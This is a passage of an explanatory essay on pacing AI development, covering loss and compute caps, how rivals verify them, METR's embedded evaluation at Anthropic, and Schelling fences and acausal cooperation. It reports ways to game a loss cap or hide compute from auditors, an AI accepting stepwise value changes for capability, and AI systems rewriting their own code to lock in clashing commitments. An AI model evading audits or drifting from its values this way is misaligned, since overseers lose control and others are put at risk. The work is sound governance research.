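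One clear advantage of limiting loss rather than compute is that the limit does not go out of date in the same way as training methods improve. If a company finds a way to train an equally good predictor with less compute, its loss stays the same.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" as models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test data. He suggests "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the current practice of reading the reasoning that models write out. He has not specified a limit or said who would judge compliance.

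Any such limit might not last long. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, analyses the losses OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A developer would have taken eleven months to cross Pachocki's window at the old rate, and would take about seven weeks at the new one.

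Kaplan welcomed the data but raised three objections to using loss as a limit. The first is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The table lists the loss of four OpenAI models alongside their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Faisal gives the losses, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the same scores.

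| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A cap set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, a much more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also thinks companies could cheat with almost no downside, by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text containing one, but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but might struggle to tell whether a new way of splitting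 text into tokens was meant to cheat.

Finally, he objects that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. 凤凰网 reports evidence from Anthropic that flaws in some of its thousands of training environments contributed to recent incidents.

The choice of unit also favours some companies over others. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. The same total error spread over more tokens gives a lower average, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic nearer to any limit than OpenAI. OpenAI staff quickly replied that they were not making a specific proposal and that an adjustment would be easy. They are right that it would be easy, since one can divide by the number of characters instead, and Larsen and colleagues think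 a third party could readily build a shared test set. Still, the first version of the measure happened to favour the company that proposed it, and rivals will check for that kind of advantage before they agree to a limit.

Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: a model's capabilities after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would give a fuller picture of the danger but make a worse focal point, because developers would have to agree on three more measures and a limit for each. Larsen and colleagues accept most of the criticisms of a loss cap but still support one, provided a reasonable third party administers it. They expect companies could improve a crude standard after adopting it.

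### Limits on research

Caps on compute and on loss have the same weakness as Anthropic's delay, which is that research continues in the meantime. When the cap lifts, a company can use all the better methods it has found at once, and anyone who stole them could use them before then. Some researchers therefore want to cap the compute that companies use to improve AI, including the experiments that lead to better methods. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) illustrates this with a company that cuts such work from 66 per cent of its compute to 20 per cent and uses about half of its compute to serve customers.

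Restricting capabilities work requires defining it. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) set three conditions for a definition. Restricting the activities it covers must substantially slow AI progress, the restrictions must still work when companies relabel their work to escape them, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on what counts. They observe that a very simple definition, which counts everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity, meets all three conditions.

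That definition is the counterpart of "no gas", but they have reasonable grounds for giving it up. They want companies to be free to spend compute on safety and outsiders to have access to the models, because that access spreads power and information. They try to keep the exceptions narrow. They worry much less about capping a harmless project than about missing a harmful one, and they ignore work that uses little compute. They suggest dropping some exceptions if judging them proves too hard.

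Like the definition, the percentage is unsettled. Dean and Larsen's example uses 20 per cent, while Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, mentions 10 per cent. Under a percentage cap, a company that doubles its chips can also double its research.

### What rivals can check

Suppose two governments have agreed on one of these limits, and each would keep to it as long as the other did. If neither can see what the other is doing, each has to judge from motives alone, and each knows the other would gain from cheating. An honest government can't reassure its rival, because from outside it looks the same as a careful cheat. Each may then break the limit only because it expects the other to, even though both know where the limit is.

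Training compute is hard to estimate from outside. Nesov had guessed that a family of Claude models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, but now thinks some of them took less than 10²⁶. A secret government programme would leave fewer clues than these publicly sold models.

How hard it is to detect a violation depends on the compute limit. A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is realistic for an Nvidia H100, does about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days. The table shows how many such chips a 90-day run would need to reach each limit, and assumes 1.4 kilowatts of power per chip, including servers and cooling.

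| Training compute | Chips for a 90-day run | Electric power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | about 32,000 | about 45 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | about 3,200 | about 4.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ | about 320 | about 0.45 megawatts |

A site with 32,000 chips is an industrial plant with its own substation. But 320 chips would fit in a room of an ordinary office building, and someone willing to spend a year on a prohibited training run would need only about 80. The stricter limit is therefore much harder to check. A government that lowers the threshold as training becomes more efficient also brings it closer to the point where nobody can detect a breach. Enforcing a low threshold means monitoring small clusters, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would place every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, under monitoring.

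Verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, would have to combine several methods.

| Method | What it can confirm | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | How many chips a maker sold, and to whom | Smuggled chips, and what any chip is doing | Makers hold the records, but there is no international register |
| Satellite images and power data | That a large data centre exists, and roughly its size | Small sites, and the type of work | Usable now for large sites |
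| Inspections | How many chips a site has and how they are connected | Undeclared sites | Routine in nuclear arms control, but AI has no inspectorate |
| On-chip mechanisms | Where a chip is and, in principle, what work it has done | Older chips, and any that someone has tampered with | Location checks are fairly close, workload records are still research |
| Embedded evaluators | How a company uses its compute and what its models can do | Compute that the company hides from them | Early trials |

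Lifland divides verification into two parts. Auditors have to confirm that the compute they can see is doing what the company claims, and that there is no compute they can't see. Evaluators and on-chip records help mainly with the first part, and chip records and satellites with the second.

He argues that nearly every proposal needs both, even one that never mentions compute. Amodei's waiting period is stated as a number of days, but to check it, an auditor would have to know that no hidden cluster was running the new model and that the company was not secretly getting its research done through customers' accounts or another company's model.

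For the compute that auditors can see, Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job with its owner, chips, hours and purpose. Each company would publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as harmless. An outside auditor would check the figures. They think a company determined to cheat could get around this basic version, but they believe that with further safeguards auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

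### METR at Anthropic

Outside evaluators have already tried a limited version of this. From August to October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test results, training compute, staffing and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

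METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. An outsider could have learned far less from published test scores, but the range is still too wide to enforce a limit on the pace of research. If a company had promised to go no faster than twice its old speed, an estimate with this range could not show whether it was within the limit or well over it.

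Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential information from the report. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers can therefore tell where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it.

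The access did allow METR to question the company's judgement. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If evaluators with this much access can't be sure, a rival company has little hope of knowing when another company has crossed such a threshold.

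In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic now promises to go further by embedding evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. They will monitor measures such as how the company divides its compute and the share of its research that AI performs. This might be enough to verify an agreement among American competitors, who could all admit the same evaluators and trust their findings. The Chinese government has less reason to trust an American nonprofit, and if it sent its own evaluators, they would have to see the secrets that Anthropic would not let METR publish.

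## Schelling fences and acausal coordination

Rival governments can talk and can find out something about what the other is doing. Writers in the rationalist community, a loose movement centred on the online forum LessWrong, have applied Schelling's idea to cases where neither is possible. Some ask how a person can reach a settlement with his later selves, who may want different things and will make the final decision. Others ask how agents could cooperate if they can never contact or affect each other.

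### Gandhi and the pill

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2012) imagines that someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. A Gandhi with 99 per cent of his pacifism is very unlikely to hurt anyone, and he could give the money to charity, so he accepts, and then he gets the same offer again.

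Suppose that every version of Gandhi is comfortable with losing five more points of pacifism, but no more than that. The original Gandhi would take five pills, collect $5 million and stop at 95 per cent. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill is already at 95 per cent, and he is comfortable with 90. At 90 he will be comfortable with 85. He can therefore become a murderer through a series of steps that each seem acceptable to him when he takes them.

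Gandhi could refuse the first pill, but he would give up $5 million to avoid a change he doesn't mind. Alexander suggests that he swear in advance to take five and no more. If he doesn't trust his oath, he can give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with orders to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls this kind of line a Schelling fence.

If the friend is there to enforce the limit, Gandhi can set it at any number of pills. Without the friend, the limit has to be a number that stands out. After five pills, the 95 per cent Gandhi would like to move the line to 90, but he would hate to end up at 50, and he can see that the 90 per cent Gandhi will treat the new line as he is treating the old one. If five is the only number that looks like a stopping place, he stops there, because the alternative is going all the way down. If ten looks just as good, he will persuade himself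 to go on to ten.

Alexander's other example is playing a computer game on a work night. At midnight, ten more minutes seem worth a little lost sleep, and at 12:10 they seem worth it again. A player who decided earlier in the evening to stop at midnight can tell himself that the alternative is playing until dawn. Nothing distinguishes 12:10 from 12:20, so someone who has missed midnight would do better to stop at the end of a turn.

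In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used a similar argument against coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wished to be. In *Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death*, he imagined making himself more altruistic in stages, first towards all humans, then towards animals, all living things and finally objects. The last Armstrong decides to destroy all life, because animals prey on each other and damage valuable rocks. *Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification*, a 2018 LessWrong post, puts an AI in Gandhi's place. Each version accepts a small change in its values in return for greater ability, and the changed version decides whether to accept the next one. A company's if-then commitment is also a kind of fence, since the managers who have to honour it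 will probably have more money at stake than those who made it.

A fence in the wrong place can do harm. Zero is the most salient number of pills, but a Gandhi who set his fence there would forgo $5 million. Abandoning a fence without ill effect can also discredit other fences. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of the language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Sceptics still bring this up when a company calls a new model dangerous.

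Breaching a Schelling fence does not always lead to further breaches. Alexander points out that parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years without much trouble, and suggests that this exception to free speech has itself become a Schelling point. Anyone who claims that a particular fence is the only one on a slippery slope should therefore have to show it, especially if they favor the limit it sets.

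### Superrationality

Gandhi can stop without a friend's help if he realises that his later selves will reason as he does, so that making one exception amounts to making them all. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter applied the same kind of reasoning to separate people. For a 1983 column in *Scientific American*, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985), he asked 20 friends to play a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, where A's payoff comes first.

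| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | $3, $3 | $0, $5 |
| **A defects** | $5, $0 | $1, $1 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by defecting: $5 instead of $3 if B cooperates, and $1 instead of nothing if B defects. The same is true for B. If both follow this reasoning, they get $1 each, when they could have had $3 each by cooperating.

Each friend made a single choice, which counted against all nineteen others, and none could consult anyone. Each would have received $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. Hofstadter thought the rational choice was to cooperate. He argued that if reasoning determines an answer, all rational players will reach it, just as two schoolchildren in different states who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. The players will therefore all choose alike, and each prefers that all cooperate rather than all defect. He called this reasoning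 superrationality.

Fourteen of his friends were unpersuaded and defected, earning $43 each. The six who cooperated earned $15 each, and one of them had decided by tossing a coin.

How alike do the players need to be? Suppose B makes the same choice as A with probability *p*, whichever choice A makes. A's expected payoffs are:

- from cooperating: 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*
- from defecting: 1*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*

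Cooperating is better when 3*p* > 5 − 4*p*, that is, when *p* exceeds 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Two of Hofstadter's friends chosen at random would have made the same choice about 56 per cent of the time. Each cooperator met another cooperator in only 5 of 19 games, or about 26 per cent.

Superrationality differs from a focal point in whether a player who expects the other to follow it should do the same. In heads or tails, A should name heads if she expects B to, but in the prisoner's dilemma, she gains $2 by defecting if she expects B to cooperate. J. V. Howard points out in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium. Schelling was explaining how people select one of several equilibria, whereas Hofstadter recommends cooperating, which isn't part of any equilibrium.

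Causal decision theorists, who judge an act only by what it brings about, think this is a mistake. One of Hofstadter's friends, the physicist Sidney Nagel, lost sleep over the puzzle and wanted to cooperate, but defected because his choice couldn't affect anyone else's. The game theorist Ken Binmore calls the argument for cooperating the "Symmetry Fallacy" and traces it to the psychologist Anatol Rapoport. In Binmore's view, rational players may well end up choosing alike, but only because each has found the best choice. A player who is still looking for it has to compare all the outcomes, so she can't rule out in advance those in which the two choose differently. She then finds that defecting is better for her whatever the other player does, and since the other player reasons the same way, both defect.

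Evidential decision theorists reply that a choice can be good evidence of something it doesn't cause. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, illustrates this with exact copies. If the other nineteen players are atom-for-atom duplicates in identical surroundings, and their brains work deterministically, all twenty must make the same choice. A player who defects on the grounds that the others' choices are already fixed can be sure that they have all defected too. Functional decision theorists reach the same answer by treating a decision as the output of a procedure. All twenty players run the same procedure, so a player who determines its output determines what everyone chooses.

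Philosophers have not resolved the dispute. Oesterheld cites a survey on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that divides the theories in much the same way. About 30 per cent of professional philosophers gave the causal answer and 20 per cent the evidential one. Specialists in decision theory leaned further towards the causal answer.

The evidential and functional replies are convincing for copies but much less so for ordinary people. Oesterheld thinks that people on Earth seldom reason similarly enough for these replies to apply, and that they usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices. In one of his examples, a postal worker with a nearly perfect record of predicting such games tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. After that, her own decision gives her almost no further evidence about theirs. Oesterheld therefore applies superrationality mainly to agents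 about whom a player could never get such a tip.

### Bargains across the multiverse

Physics gives some reason to think that the universe is vast or that there are many universes. Oesterheld argues that, if so, many distant agents probably think about these problems much as some humans do. They can't affect anything here, but some may care what happens here.

He imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and has already relieved most of the suffering she can. She could achieve one more unit of good by her own standards, or create a society full of art and science that is worth 100 units to distant agents with other values. One distant agent, an art lover, has little left to do for art but could easily relieve a great deal of suffering. If the two reason alike, her choice to help the art lover's cause is evidence that the art lover is helping hers.

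In the simplest version, *n* agents always make the same choice. Each can produce *b* units for its own values or *c* units for each of *k* agents picked at random. If they all help, each can expect to be picked *n* × *k*/*n* = *k* times and so to receive *kc* units. Helping is therefore better whenever *kc* exceeds *b*. Unlike in an ordinary trade, the agents that one agent helps need not be the ones that help it.

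Once the agents' situations differ, it is no longer clear what each should do for the others. Oesterheld illustrates this with three players who can send each other cakes but can't talk. Player 1 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry and has one of each. Player 2 likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla and has three vanilla cakes. Player 3 likes both equally and has one strawberry cake. The table shows how much each player values their own cakes before any exchange and under three possible divisions. Only values in the same column can be compared.

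| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 gets three vanilla, 2 gets one strawberry, 3 gets one of each | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 gets two vanilla, 2 gets two strawberry, 3 gets two vanilla | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 gets two vanilla, 2 gets one strawberry, 3 gets one strawberry and two vanilla | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Every division leaves everyone better off than if they kept their own cakes, but each player has a different favourite. Allowing fractions of a cake adds infinitely many more possible divisions. Even if the players know that they all reason alike, they cannot work out from that alone which division to carry out.

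Oesterheld proposes that all the agents pursue one shared goal, a weighted sum of everyone's values, with the weights set so that each agent expects the same gain. But there is no natural common scale for comparing one agent's gains with another's. He considers several ways to set one and leaves the choice open. The agents would need one scale to stand out to all of them, and they could not rely on convention, as drivers do when they keep to one side of the road.

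He does give a case in which salience lets people coordinate without contact. An oil trillionaire writes to 20 people, offering $1 billion to each person who replies if exactly five do, and nothing otherwise. If they choose at random, their best strategy is for each to reply with probability 1/4, which succeeds about 20 per cent of the time. But if the letters are numbered from 1 to 20, the players can each decide, before looking at their own number, that 1 to 5 should reply. The set 3, 7, 8, 11 and 12 would work equally well if everyone chose it, but nobody would expect the others to choose it. Distant civilisations have no such numbering to use.

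The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Oesterheld's paper, now calls the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds. The center's *Overview* lists work on it as recent as 2025 but says it is not currently a research priority there.

### Norms nobody has discussed

Andrew Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, thinks we should work out what most civilisations would accept as a norm rather than look for separate bargains with particular distant agents. He thinks this is more efficient because whatever is common among civilisations becomes a Schelling point for what they agree is right. His main candidate is a norm of respecting boundaries, such as skin, the walls of a home, a computer firewall or a national border, by getting consent before crossing them.

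Earlier stories about such agreements had civilisations simulating each other's simulations of each other, without end. Critch replaces this with a short proof, known as Payor's lemma. Let *x* mean that everyone keeps a certain norm, and □*x* mean that *x* is provable. Suppose the agents have a policy of keeping the norm if they can prove that a proof of compliance would lead to compliance. It follows that they keep it:

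1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*), since if *x* is true, it is true whether or not anyone can prove it.
2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*), because line 1 is provable.
3. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, which is the agents' policy.
4. □*x* → *x*, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□*x* → *x*), because line 4 is now proved.
6. *x*, from lines 3 and 5.

The proof shows that agents can rely on each other's reasoning without an infinite regress. But it works equally well for any norm, so it doesn't determine which one they should adopt. A LessWrong reviewer of Critch's essay suggested that most civilisations might abhor logarithmic spirals for reasons unknown to humans, in which case people would be breaking an important norm without knowing it. The reviewer also doubted that agents could find such proofs in practice. Critch strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey these norms.

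*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026) extends the idea to moral questions. It asks how every kind of successful civilisation would answer a question such as "Is lying bad?" if each were trying to give the most common answer. The argument relies partly on the number of participants. Someone who has to meet ten strangers in Paris without arranging a place can be more confident in choosing the Eiffel Tower than someone meeting only one. They are also more willing to make the trip, which makes the others more confident too.

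That is plausible for strangers who have all heard of the Eiffel Tower. All possible civilisations form a larger group, but its members have far less in common. Even at one university, students stopped thinking of Grand Central as a meeting place within fifty years. The question also allows only two answers, while the cake players had infinitely many.

### Commitment races

People may follow a focal point even when it favours someone else. *anchoring for coordination*, a LessWrong post on Schelling's book, prompted a discussion of his game in which three players, labelled A, B and C, had to write the three letters in the same order. The player whose letter came first won the most. Seven eighths of the Cs wrote ABC, although it gave them the smallest prize. An agent that could make its preferred option the obvious one might therefore get others to choose it even when another option would be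 better for them.

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, worries about what happens when every agent tries to commit first. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash. Kokotajlo argues that agents who care only about consequences will want to commit before their rivals do, and so before they have thought carefully. Agents can be in such a race even without a shared clock, because one is ahead of another if the second works out what the first has committed to before making its own commitment.

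He imagines two advanced AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share. One defines fairness by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Suppose they have 100 units to divide, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky system can use all 100 while the Nash system can use only 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives about 67 to the system that can use everything and 33 to the other. Each system demands the share its own definition gives it, so their demands total about 117 units. When they meet years later, each sees the other as a bully, and they go to war.

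Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to commit early would lead even very capable AI systems to make commitments before they were wise enough to foresee the problem. He also thinks AI systems could bind themselves more firmly than people can, by changing their own code. One possible remedy is a compulsory delay before any commitment takes effect, so that agents can withdraw commitments that clash, but all the agents would first have to adopt the same procedure. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is large, and his argument assumes agents that think only about consequences and give little weight to their reputations.

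### Tests on language models

Existing AI systems can find focal points, at least when the clues come from human culture. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models the multiple-choice questions that an earlier study had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, 14 from each city. Players were asked to pick any answer, guess what someone else would pick, or try to match a partner. The researchers ran each question 90 times, with the answers in three random orders, and measured how often two randomly chosen players gave the same answer.

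When told simply to pick an answer, the models matched each other more often than people did. When the aim was to coordinate, they stayed competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Models tended to choose whichever option was central in some way, while people drew on a wider range of clues. Asking the models for the answer most culturally relevant to humans raised their performance to human level or above, but asking for the most salient answer had little effect.

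Longer reasoning didn't help the models converge and sometimes made them converge less, although Hofstadter expected careful reasoners to converge. OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B often wrote a longer justification and then chose the first option on the list, which was useless because the order had been shuffled.

Aharon and colleagues also tested two GPT-oss models on a game in which two players divide discs on a board and are penalized for each disc they dispute. The larger model did about as well as a strategy of giving each disc to the nearer player. It left few discs in dispute, and both players scored well. The main results come from open models that are well behind the best of late 2026, so newer models may do better.

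None of these games tests superrationality. The first set of questions rewards matching answers and the second rewards avoiding disputes, so a strict causal decision theorist would have reason to coordinate in both. The prompt that helped most also pointed the models to human culture, which distant civilisations would not share. Models from the same family matched each other especially often, the kind of similarity Hofstadter's argument depends on, but two copies can give the same answer without either taking the other into account. A better test would have a model play one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself and one against an unrelated program. A model that cooperated only with its copy might be reasoning as Hofstadter hoped, or it might be repeating an argument it learned from his column.
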